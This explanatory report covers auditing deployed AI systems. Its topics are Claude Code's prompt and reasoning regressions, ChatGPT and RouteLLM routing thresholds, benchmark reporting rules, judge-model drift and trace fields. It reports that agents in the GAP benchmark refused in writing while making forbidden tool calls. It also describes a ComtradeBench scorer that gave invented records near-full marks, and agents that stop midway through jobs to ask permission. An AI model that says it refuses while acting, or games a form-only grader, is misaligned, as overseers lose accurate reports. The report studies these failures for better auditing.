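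A record of versions would have let engineers trace the reasoning bug to a release. If every complaint had included a version number and the session's idle time, the reports of forgetfulness would have clustered in stale sessions on versions released between 26 March and 10 April. Engineers could have started with the first of those releases and checked its few changes to the conversation history. The public changelog doesn't help, because it mentions neither the trimming of old reasoning nor the fix. arknill assigned the bug to version 2.1.85, but Anthropic's changelog dates both 2.1.84 and 2.1.85 to 26 March, and the postmortem doesn't say which one contained it.

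The right version number would not have explained the bug either. An accurate entry for the change would have described its intended effect, which was to clear old reasoning once. Two people on the same version could also get different behaviour depending on which experiments their sessions were in, so those assignments belong in the record made when a run starts. The requests would have exposed the fault, because every one of them contained the instruction to discard reasoning. Anthropic added an option to log complete requests and responses on 16 April, six days after the fix.

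A record would have helped most with the length limit, because the change was a single sentence with a date. Outsiders had no official way to learn of it. The changelog doesn't mention that it was added, and NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.116*, a copy of the 20 April notes, doesn't list its removal. Afterwards a Reddit user reported that the instructions were still there, and InfoQ took the improvement this user got from a workaround as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. That is weak evidence, because it comes from one person and the phrases the user objected to, such as "short and concise", are not in the line that Anthropic quoted. They may well have been other instructions that Anthropic never said it would remove. A dated, public copy of the prompt would have shown whether the length limit was still there.

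A record of the line's intended scope would also have been useful inside the company. The team wrote the line with Opus 4.7's wordiness in mind, but it also went to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic used ablation to test whether a changed line had caused the drop. An engineer removes one line from the prompt, runs the same evaluation with everything else unchanged, and compares the scores. In a hypothetical case, an agent solves 80% of its test tasks with the full prompt. If it solves 80% without line A but 83% without line B, line B was lowering the score by about three points. Cox and colleagues applied the same logic to the AFNI bug by running the old program beside the corrected one.

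Anthropic's ablations used a broader set of evaluations than the tests before release, and in one of them the length limit accounted for a 3% drop on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company immediately removed the line, which was a sensible decision on modest evidence. The postmortem doesn't give the size of the evaluation, and chance alone can produce a difference this large. If an agent solves 80% of 1,000 tasks, two independent runs with the same prompt can easily differ by up to 3.5 percentage points. Someone who checks many evaluations is also likely to find one with a drop. But the drop appeared on both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The result doesn't show how much of the users' frustration came from this line, which was in force for only four days.

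Ablation also measures a line's effect only in combination with the rest of the prompt. Anthropic wrote that the length limit did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same line might have been harmless in the February prompt. If either of two lines is enough to make the agent too terse, removing just one changes nothing, and both appear harmless. Testing pairs would catch this, but a 50-line prompt has 1,225 pairs, compared with 50 single removals, and each test has to run separately for every model. Engineers can reduce the work by starting with the lines that changed shortly before the complaints, if someone kept the earlier versions of the prompt.

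### The remedies and later reports on them

Anthropic announced that more of its staff would use the exact public build. It would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every system prompt change, along with further ablations, and it had built new tools to make prompt changes "easier to review and audit". It told its developers to confine a change meant for one model to that model. Changes that might make the agent less capable would get a trial period and a gradual release. Anthropic also set out to improve its automated code reviewer. Given the faulty code from March and the related repositories, the reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

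By July some of this was in place, as team members Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar described in an on-stage interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). The system prompt now had a named owner who had to approve any change to it. Each model had its own prompt, and the newest models' prompt was 80% shorter than before. Wu said the team couldn't be completely confident that an edit to the prompt improved the product. It ran a set of outside evaluations and a larger internal set, and was adding tests for habits that users disliked, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. Neither Wu nor Shihipar described the auditing tools announced in April. Anthropic still didn't publish Claude Code's prompts, so Willison had to intercept the program's traffic to read them. Wu said she would note his request to publish them.

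The best figures so far are about code in general. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that between June and September the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but a team reverts only the faults it notices, and in March nobody could find them. New features still go to employees first, behind a switch. That catches many problems early, but it means staff and customers run different configurations for a while, as they did in the spring.

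In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) criticizes the automated reviewer because every reviewer in the process is a Claude model and may share the same blind spots. In 51 cases, paddo had a different company's model review a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. As paddo admits, the comparison is rough. Some of the bugs were introduced after Claude's review, one large change accounted for 12 of the 29, and Claude had been running at medium effort.

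## Routing rules in ChatGPT and in RouteLLM

Claude Code's effort setting changed how long a model thought about a request, whereas a routing rule changes which model receives it. Two people can therefore ask the same product the same question and get answers from models of very different ability. OpenAI has described what ChatGPT's router takes into account, but not its settings. RouteLLM, an open-source router, has a public formula and public thresholds, which makes it easier to see what else an auditor needs to know to interpret a threshold.

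### ChatGPT's router and its first day

The GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 included a fast main model, a "thinking" model for deeper reasoning, a mini version of each, and a thinking-pro version (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented automatic routing as a solution to a confusing list of models.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a mini model took over. OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included users' manual switches between models, their preferences among responses, and measured correctness. The rule could therefore change without anyone editing it, so an approval from August might not cover the router running in October. An auditor would need to know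 which version of the router handled a given message.

ChatGPT's router failed on GPT-5's launch day. Altman said the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been out of commission "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) carried the same explanation. Presumably the fast model answered questions that should have gone to the thinking model, though Altman didn't say so. Anyone who tested ChatGPT that day and reported the results as GPT-5's may have been testing mostly the fast model. A record of the model behind each answer could identify the affected ones, but the date alone can't, because the fault lasted only part of the day and Altman's statement didn't give the hours.

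Altman also announced changes to the router's "decision boundary", so that users would get the right model more often. If ChatGPT improved on 8 August, users could not tell how much of the improvement came from the repair and how much from the new boundary.

He promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Within days, users could see the model's name by hovering over the Regenerate button, as The Decoder reported, and could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking.

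### Sensitive conversations

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Its tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Once such a rule is running, a record of the model the user chose no longer reliably shows which model answered.

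By late September, users were complaining about model switches they hadn't asked for. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI had started testing a safety router that worked message by message and switched models only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users weren't notified of a switch, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they couldn't turn the feature off.

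Asking the chatbot which model answered is a poor substitute for a record, because the user first has to suspect a switch. The router also handled each message separately, so the question may have gone to a different model from the message before it.

According to an OpenAI help article that users discussed on the company's forum in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), some answers carried the label "Used GPT-5". One user there complained that the phone app didn't make the switch visible, and accused OpenAI of rerouting harmless prompts to save resources. Readers couldn't use the label to check that accusation, because it showed the model but not the reason for the switch.

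On 3 October, OpenAI changed where these conversations went. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, it updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, which now handled signs of distress as well as the thinking model did. If a user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning, such a conversation would go to GPT-5 Instant. The same message could have reached a reasoning model in September and a fast one in October, and an auditor who knew only that safety routing was on couldn't tell which model had received it.

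### Routing in ChatGPT by late 2026

Over the following year OpenAI withdrew most of the automatic switching that it had launched with GPT-5. These are the main steps in the release notes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 starts to roll out with automatic switching |
| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose Auto, Fast or Thinking |
| 11 December 2025 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends on the Free and Go plans |
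| 17 March 2026 | On paid plans other than Go, automatic switching becomes a setting, already on for people whose last chat used Auto |
| 14 September 2026 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends on the Plus and Pro plans |

By the end of October 2026, most paying users chose how much thinking the model did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists one model, GPT-6 Sol, for every level from Instant to Extra High. This is close to the single model OpenAI said it was planning in 2025. Business customers still had a setting that let ChatGPT add thinking automatically.

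Other kinds of routing remained. On the Plus and Pro plans, ChatGPT could still switch models for safety. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan used up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance, ChatGPT automatically moved them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. At other thinking limits, ChatGPT may continue with another available model, which the help page doesn't name. Some fallback models never appear in the menu, and OpenAI replaced the one behind its Instant models in April 2026 and again in July. Since April, ChatGPT has also given quick, unpersonalised replies to common questions when it has a "high-confidence answer ready". This implies a threshold, but the notes don't specify it.

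An auditor can't tell from these pages which model a particular user had on 20 October. According to the release notes for 7 October, GPT-6 Luna would start rolling out to Free and Go users the next day. The help page, which OpenAI updated late that month, still lists GPT-5.6 Luna for them. A gradual rollout may explain the difference.

According to OpenAI's help page on GPT-5.5, in June 2026 ChatGPT didn't always display the reasoning when Instant had passed a request to Thinking and the reasoning was brief. The absence of displayed reasoning therefore didn't prove that Instant had answered.

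A record that gives the correct model name can still be incomplete. In January 2026 OpenAI deliberately shortened two of the thinking levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking and unintentionally shortened a third, Extended, which it restored on 4 February. The model's name and the level's label stayed the same throughout.

### How RouteLLM turns a score into a choice

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, described a method for choosing between two models, a strong and expensive one and a weak and cheap one. For each query q, the router estimates P(strong wins | q), the probability that the strong model would give the better answer. It then compares this score with a threshold, α:

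- If P(strong wins | q) ≥ α, the query goes to the strong model.
- If P(strong wins | q) < α, the query goes to the weak model.

Raising the threshold α saves money but lowers quality, because fewer queries go to the strong model. The share of strong-model calls is the fraction of all queries that score α or above.

The router learns to estimate the probability from past comparisons. Ong and colleagues started with 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Any given pair of models had been compared too rarely to learn from, so they sorted the models into ten tiers by their scores on the site and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. For some versions of the router, they added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. A company that installs one of these versions therefore relies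 partly on GPT-4's judgments of which answers are better, in addition to those of any judge model of its own.

Nobody can pick a sensible α by thinking about probabilities alone, so RouteLLM's users calibrate it:

1. They take a sample of queries and run the router on each one.
2. They sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. They decide what share of queries the strong model should get.
4. They set α at the score that has this share of the sample at or above it.

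The project's instructions, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, give an example in which GPT-4 is the strong model and the target is to send it 50% of queries from Chatbot Arena. For the router called "mf" (matrix factorization), the threshold is 0.11593, and GPT-4 gets every query that scores at least that high. Only about half of the sample does, even though the threshold looks low when read as a probability (a 12% chance that GPT-4 will do better). The threshold depends on how this router's scores were distributed over these queries.

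### The same threshold on other queries

In this invented example, a calibration sample is half hard queries and half easy ones, and 80% of the hard queries and 20% of the easy ones score at or above the threshold of 0.11593. The strong model therefore gets 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% of the sample, as intended. Two companies then copy the threshold without recalibrating it. The costs are based on queries of equal length and the prices Ong and colleagues estimated, $24.70 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) for GPT-4 and $0.24 for the weak model, Mixtral 8x7B.

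| Queries | Hard | Easy | Share to strong model | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration sample | 50% | 50% | 50% | $12.47 |
| Customer-service desk | 10% | 90% | 26% | $6.60 |
| Programming assistant | 90% | 10% | 74% | $18.34 |

All three use 0.11593. The programming assistant sends almost three times as large a share of its queries to the strong model as the customer-service desk does, and neither sends the 50% that the instructions suggest. The share can also change within one company as its customers start asking different questions, even though the configuration file stays the same.

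The router's version matters as much as the queries. Ong and colleagues measured what share of calls had to go to GPT-4 to close half of the gap in test scores between Mixtral and GPT-4. A router that chose at random would need about 50%. These are the results for the matrix-factorization router:

| Test | Trained on Arena votes only | Trained with added data |
|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (open-ended questions) | 25.3% | 13.4% |
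| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 45.0% | 35.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.6% | 38.8% |

The added data were the comparisons judged by GPT-4 or, for MMLU, about 1,500 questions with known answers. On school mathematics, the router trained only on votes did slightly worse than chance. The researchers attributed the differences between tests mainly to how closely the questions resembled the training data. They couldn't clearly explain why different types of router trained on the same data performed differently on the same test. A log entry of "RouteLLM, mf" doesn't identify the training data, which matters because two routers that fit this description can score the same query differently.

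The pair of models can also change. Ong and colleagues used their routers, without retraining, to choose between two Claude models and between two Llama models, and the routers still did much better than chance. An auditor therefore can't assume that an unchanged router and threshold are still choosing between the same two models.

RouteLLM's models are now old, but the approach is still in use. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested RouteLLM's routers to study how fragile routing is. NVIDIA's *Stage-Router Routing* documents a newer router that also compares a score with a threshold. Its score measures how firmly the evidence points to one tier of models, and a request leaves the default tier only if the score clears the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore keeps more work on the default tier, which can be either the capable or the efficient one. In RouteLLM, raising α keeps more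 work on the cheaper models. A log therefore has to record the direction of the comparison along with the threshold.

### The minimum routing record

Saving seven fields with each request would have let an auditor answer most of the questions above. The record below shows these fields for the refund shop's claim of 3 March, with invented values. The routing threshold of 0.22 is separate from the 0.7 threshold at which the shop pays.

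| Field | Entry for the claim | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate models | Exact versions of the cheap and the strong model | Someone replaces a model behind an unchanged rule |
| Score | 0.31 | The auditor can't tell a clear case from a close one |
| Threshold | 0.22; this score or above goes to the strong model | The auditor reads the comparison backwards |
| Rule version | Router 1.4 | A retrained router scores the same claim differently |
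| Calibration source | 2,000 claims from November; target of 30% to the strong model | Nobody can tell what the 0.22 was meant to achieve |
| Model chosen | Strong | The auditor mistakes a fallback for the router's choice |
| Fallback taken | Cheap model, because the strong one was busy | The auditor credits the draft to the wrong model |

If a router can override the user's choice, as ChatGPT's can, the record should also include that choice and the reason for the override. If a model has several thinking levels, its entry should include the level used.

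The router picked the strong model for this claim, but the draft that scored 0.72 came from a fallback to the cheap model. In an ordinary trace, the time-ordered record of a run, the model name would show only that the cheap model drafted this decision, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the router had rated the claim as easy.

With the scores of all the March claims, the auditor can also check the calibration. Suppose 42% of them scored 0.22 or above, against a target of 30%, because the mix of claims had changed. In November most customers were reporting parcels that never arrived, but by March many more were disputing damage, which is harder to judge. The strong model was therefore getting a 40% larger share of the claims than the shop had planned, which would explain why it was busy. A review of configuration changes would have found nothing, because nobody had changed the threshold.

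## Scoring rules in agent benchmarks

The refund shop can't easily check its judge, because for most claims nobody knows independently what the right decision was. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scorer that turns an agent's results into a published number. The scorer applies evaluative criteria just as the shop's judge does, but it is easier to check because the benchmark's builders usually know the right answers. If someone has kept the agent's output, other researchers can apply different criteria to it and see how much the number changes.

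### Rollouts, views and reporting rules

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes a format for publishing agent results. The format is based on four terms, illustrated here with an invented example. A developer tests the refund agent on 200 old claims. The agent decides 144 correctly and 36 wrongly, and the other 20 runs crash.

- A rollout is one run of the agent on one task. The rollout record holds the task, the messages and tool calls, what the tools returned, the timings and how the run ended, including any crash.
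- A view is the part of the record that a particular analysis reads. Here it is the agent's final decision, the correct decision and whether the run finished.
- A reporting rule turns the view into a score. A rule that counts crashes as wrong decisions gives 144 out of 200, or 72%. A rule that leaves crashes out gives 144 out of 180, or 80%.
- A drops manifest lists what the analysis left out. Under the second rule it lists the 20 crashed runs, and under either rule it lists the tool calls and timings.

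A rollout card is the record published together with its reporting rules and drops manifests. Readers can use the card to work out the 72%, which they couldn't do from the 80% alone. Someone who wants to know how long customers would wait can see from the manifest that the score doesn't include timings, and can find them in the full record.

Researchers can also use existing records to answer new questions. The published data for GAP, a benchmark on harmful requests, include separate labels for agents' text and tool calls. Among the 4,855 responses whose text was labelled safe, Masters and colleagues found 1,002 (about a fifth) in which the agent had made a forbidden tool call. In nearly all of these, the agent had refused in writing.

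### What happens to failed runs

In April 2026 Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular repositories of evaluation and training code. They looked at what each program does when a run crashes, a judge fails or an answer is unreadable. None of the 50 showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. Eleven absorbed serious failures into the score, 31 dropped failures without a visible count, and 9 logged them somewhere else. (These add up to 51 because one repository handles two groups of tests differently.)

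The programs don't even agree on what to do with a reply they can't read:

| Program | Treatment of an unreadable reply | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Records a fail with a score of 0 | Looks the same as a very bad answer |
| OpenAI Evals, one of its graders | Gives the lowest available score | Lowers the average |
| FastChat, for the MT-Bench test | Records −1, then leaves it out of the average | The answer disappears |
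| simple-evals, for the SimpleQA test | Marks the question as not attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions ignores it |

The audit covers repositories whose own code computes scores that papers cite, so it doesn't estimate how common the problem is across all agent software. Inspect AI, another evaluation library, came closest to good practice. By default it alerts users to individual errors, but users often switch this off and then get no count of failures by type.

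The paper also lists 37 discrepancies between reporting rules, of which 22 concern task success, 9 concern costs or token counts, and 6 concern timing. In one of them, LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with one group's evaluation code and 48.8 with another's, because the two used different prompt templates and extracted answers differently.

This list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. By the paper's classification, only 5 of the 37 entries evaluate the same output or the same model call in two ways. Four of those are about costs and token counts. The fifth is a gap of 15.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, between SWE-agent and Agentless, two agents that both ran GPT-4o. Because the agents differ, most of the gap is probably unrelated to reporting. SWE-agent submitted no solution for 50 problems and Agentless submitted none for 4. Counting these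 as failures gives the 15.6-point gap, and excluding them reduces it to 13.3, so the reporting rule accounts for 2.3 points.

### Grading the same output twice

The regrading experiment is more convincing. Masters and colleagues took archived outputs from several benchmarks and changed only the reporting rule.

| Benchmark | Rules compared | Largest change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Different evaluation code | 0.6 points |
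| GPQA (science questions) | Different ways of extracting the answer | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed matching rules and judge models | 4.2 points |
| tau-bench (customer service) | Final database state, or the tool calls made | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (data-science competitions) | Above the median, or gold medal only | 20.9 points |

On MLE-Bench, the same submissions have a pass rate of 34.2% if a pass means beating the median competitor and 13.3% if it means winning a gold medal. Comparing the pass rates in two papers can therefore mislead a reader if the papers define a pass differently.

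On tau-bench, the choice of scoring rule reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This result is more troubling because both kinds of rule are reasonable attempts to measure the same thing. One checks whether the database is in the right state at the end of the conversation, and the other compares the agent's tool calls with a reference list. An agent that looks up an order twice before issuing the correct refund could pass the first check and fail the second.

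Masters and colleagues conclude that scores depend more on the reporting rule as tasks become more complex. Their results are consistent with this, but the size of each change also depends on how different the chosen rules were, and "above the median" is a much less strict rule than "gold medal only".

### A scorer that graded form

Regrading can't help if every agent's output is identical. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, and reported it in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. In ComtradeBench, an agent downloads trade records page by page from a simulated service that sometimes fails, repeats records or mixes in rows of totals. The agent has to retry after faults, remove the duplicates and totals, and submit the cleaned records. Two leading models each averaged 97.5 out of 100 on the published leaderboard. A simple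 script with no language model scored 96.8.

The benchmark's scaffold handled retries, pagination, deduplication and submission, so the model made none of the decisions the benchmark was supposed to test. The scorer judged "correctness" by checking whether the number of rows matched the number the agent had declared, and never compared the submitted records with the true ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scorer with three prepared submissions. The correct set of 2,345 records and a set of 2,345 invented records in the right format both scored 0.987. An empty file with tidy paperwork scored 0.648. In a related test, correct records with a contradictory description lost 0.398, so an agent could lose far more for a contradictory description than for invented records.

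They then ran a two-by-two experiment on one of the tasks, removing duplicates from a set of 25 records. One factor was the scaffold, either the original or a slim version that left every decision to the model. The other was the scorer, either the original or a comparison with the true records. The comparison used the F1 score, which is 1 if the agent submits all the right records and no wrong ones, and 0 if it submits no right ones. Seven models did the task five times with each scaffold, and both scorers graded every run. Five of the models illustrate the pattern:

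| Scaffold and scorer | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, original scorer | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Original scaffold, true records | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slim scaffold, original scorer | 0.902 | 0.768 | 0.614 | 0.000 | 0.523 |
| Slim scaffold, true records | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

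Changing only the scorer left all seven models tied, because the original scaffold had produced byte-for-byte identical submissions. Changing only the scaffold separated the models, but the scores were wrong. Llama got 0.523 without submitting any correct records, while GPT-5 got only 0.768 for perfect data. The scores reflected data quality only after both the scorer and the scaffold were changed.

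The faulty scorer also affected the test of a preregistered hypothesis that agents do worse when faults build up during a run than when they stay constant. The original scorer showed a small effect for GPT-5, but the effect was practically zero when the researchers compared the same runs with the true records.

The repair has its own problem, because the slim scaffold requires a model to write out every record itself. Llama fetched most of the data under an intermediate scaffold but submitted an empty file under the slim one. Its score of zero therefore reflects trouble with this clerical step as well as with the decisions being studied. The researchers excluded a larger task with 750 records because every model's output limit was too low to finish it.

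Scorers that grade mainly form seem to be rare. Zhang and colleagues classified the scorers of nine benchmarks, and had to read the source code to classify five of them. Only ComtradeBench graded mainly form, while six graded mainly the outcome. In tau-bench, for example, a conversation that had passed scored zero after the researchers corrupted a single database entry. ToolBench used a judge model with no correct answer to compare against, so a made-up answer that sounded confident could pass there too.

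### The same model in different scaffolds

Even with a sound scorer, a score depends on both the model and the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, and a single model's average reward varied by up to 0.267 across scaffolds. The table shows this result alongside two comparisons from other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Lower result | Higher result |
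|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, retail tasks | GPT-4o | 6 of 15 (react) | 10 of 15 (tool-calling) |
| SWE-Bench Mobile | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 of 50 (OpenCode) | 6 of 50 (Cursor) |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | GPT-5.4, medium effort | 20 of 39 (CORE-Agent) | 37 of 39 (Codex CLI) |

The shift of 0.267 on tau-bench is a difference of four tasks, each attempted once. Repeating one combination of model and scaffold with nothing changed moved its result by two tasks. The react scaffold scored worst with all three models, which suggests a real effect, but the sample is too small to support the observed changes in ranking.

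In *SWE-Bench Mobile*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on features from the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. Opus 4.5 completed 12% of the tasks in Cursor and 2% in OpenCode. They call this a sixfold gap, but the difference is five tasks, and if the two scaffolds were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in nine. GPT-5.1 did better in OpenCode, where it completed 6% of the tasks, than in Cursor, where it completed 2%.

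As Gertler and colleagues point out, the comparison did not give the model equal compute in the two scaffolds. A task took 15.0 minutes and cost $3.50 in Cursor, against 8.2 minutes and $9.33 in OpenCode. OpenCode did worse while spending more money but less time, so it is hard to say which way equal resources would move the result. The tests check the text of the agent's code changes without running the app. Tian and colleagues state their reporting rule, under which a missing submission counts as a failure of every test for that task.

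CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers from their code, has a longer history of score gaps between scaffolds. In its early results, cited by Gertler and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks with CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for the benchmark, and 6.7% with the general-purpose AutoGPT. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post of 3 December 2025, Sayash Kapoor reported that a scaffold using Claude Code had drastically outperformed CORE-Agent with the same model, "especially after fixing a few grading errors", so both the scaffold and the grading had changed.

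Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later read the logs and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. On the corrected version, Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 35 with Claude Code, a small difference. Defective tasks and grading may explain much of the earlier gap, though the set of tasks had also changed. The gap between scaffolds for GPT-5.4 is much too large to be chance. GPT-5.4 did worst with CORE-Agent, but Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks with it, so a ranking of scaffolds made with one model may not hold for another.

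The scaffold can also change the measured gap between two models. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports scores of 50.5% for GPT-5.4 and 37.4% for the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano in a scaffold with only a command line. In Codex CLI they scored 54.7% and 52.1%, which narrows the gap from 13.1 points to 2.6 and could change which model a company buys. Safety results also vary by scaffold. In *HarnessSafe*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured safety scores (higher is safer) of 39.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code and 62.3 for the same model in Codex CLI.

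### When the judge or the rubric changes

If the scorer is a language model, replacing that model changes the criteria even if the prompt and the threshold stay the same. Zhang and Yang (2026) measured this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, using research proposals adapted from machine-learning conference papers. They replaced each of three judges with its successor and changed nothing else.

The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, and the new Gemma judge may have been slightly stricter. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of those in the top 30% changed. Turnover in the top 30% was also high for Qwen (37%) and Gemma (39%), although part of it must be noise, since a judge doesn't always repeat its own scores exactly. The Mistral judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who spot-checked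 them might have noticed nothing wrong.

Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways a new judge can differ from the old one. The scores below are invented for three refund drafts, and the shop's threshold is 0.7.

| Change | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Paid | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.85 | B, C | |
| All scores shift | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.95 | A, B, C | Raise the threshold to 0.8 |
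| The order changes | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 | A, C | Score the drafts again; no threshold restores the old result |
| The scores collapse | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | A, B, C | Don't use the new judge |

They suggest diagnosing the change with about 200 judge calls on a stored sample before the new judge is used for anything important. They chose the test's cut-offs after seeing some of the data, but it then gave the right diagnosis for two further pairs of judges. The sample has to resemble the real work, because the Mistral judge that failed on proposals could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones.

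Other studies also found large changes in scoring between model versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions as essay graders and found that severity changed in every pair, in no consistent direction. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested Claude models as reviewers of scientific papers. When the prompt stated that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked for ratings to match, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of 24 papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. An auditor who found that prompt in a log would know the intended criterion but could not reliably tell from it what criterion the model had applied.

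A fall in a deployed system's scores can mean that the agent got worse or that the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests a statistical method for telling these apart. The changes to the judge in its experiments included a switch to a smaller model and a harsher grading prompt. A simpler check is to have the judge regrade some old outputs from time to time. Those outputs can't have changed, so if their scores move by more than the usual noise, the judge has changed.

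Human graders change their criteria as well. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, described "criteria drift" while studying a tool that helps people write automatic evaluations. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out their criteria, and some criteria seem to depend on the outputs a person has seen. At the refund shop, a clerk marking sample drafts might have no rule about vouchers until the fortieth draft offers the customer both a refund and a voucher. Once the clerk adds a rule, the marks on the first 39 drafts are out of date.

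A team that forbade revising its rubric would be stuck with a worse one, so revising it isn't careless. But the rubric needs a version and a date, and each mark needs to be recorded with the version the grader used. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether two drafts got different marks because the drafts differed or because the rubric changed.

### A deployed judge is also a scorer

The shop's judge and its threshold of 0.7 together form a scorer, so they can have some of the same faults as benchmark scorers. If the shop grades with Promptfoo, an unreadable reply from the judge is recorded as a fail with a score of 0. After two such replies the claim goes to a clerk, and the log shows two drafts that scored 0, though both may have been fine. If the provider changes the format of the judge's replies and they become unreadable, more claims will go to clerks, and the team may waste days looking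 for a fault in the worker. Storing the judge's raw reply and a separate error mark would prevent this misdiagnosis.

The judge may also reward form over fact, because it scores how well a draft fits the refund policy, and a draft can fit the policy while inventing a lost parcel. The shop can test for this by changing one decisive fact in a correct draft and leaving the rest of the wording alone, much as Zhang and colleagues tested tau-bench's scorer. If the score stays at 0.85, it doesn't depend on that fact. The shop should also check how an agent that does nothing would score on its test claims. On tau-bench, such an agent is counted as solving 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

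The scaffold half of the confound matters less to the shop than to a researcher. A researcher has trouble measuring a model if the scaffold makes the hard decisions, but the shop only needs the whole system to pay the right claims. If a cheap model and an expensive one score the same because of the scaffold, the shop has a good reason to buy the cheap one, provided that the scorer is sound and the scaffold doesn't change.

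Recording a scoring rule doesn't make it valid. ComtradeBench's scorer was fixed, public code that gave the same result every time. Even if a log had recorded its exact version and every setting, the invented records would still have scored 0.987. Because the code was public, Zhang and colleagues could see what the scorer compared and test it with forged data. To do the same for the claim of 3 March, the shop's auditor needs the grading prompt and everything else the judge received with the draft. If the delivery record wasn't included, the score of 0.72 can't have depended on whether the parcel arrived.

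## What execution traces capture

The refund shop's auditor would probably start with the trace of the claim to find the grading prompt that the judge received on 3 March. Engineers save traces mainly to find errors and slow steps, so a trace may well leave out what an auditor needs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a shared vocabulary for traces of all kinds of software, including AI applications. It mostly covers which steps ran and how long they took. The provenance standard W3C PROV describes what each item was derived from, and *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it to cover AI agents.

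### OpenTelemetry's fields for a model call

OpenTelemetry builds a trace from spans, which are timed steps such as model calls or tool calls. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five agents that record their calls with OpenTelemetry, so that engineers can connect a wrong answer to the routing decision, tool call or model call behind it. However, each agent writes a separate log, so anyone following one request through several agents has to join the logs.

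OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each field a standard name and a requirement level. These were the main fields for a model call in April 2026:

| Level | Fields | In the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider | A chat request to a certain provider |
| Required if available | Model requested | The name in the shop's code |
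| Recommended | Model that answered, temperature, output limit, reason the model stopped, token counts | The version that wrote the draft |
| Opt-in | System instructions, chat history, replies, tool definitions | The worker's instructions and the grading prompt |

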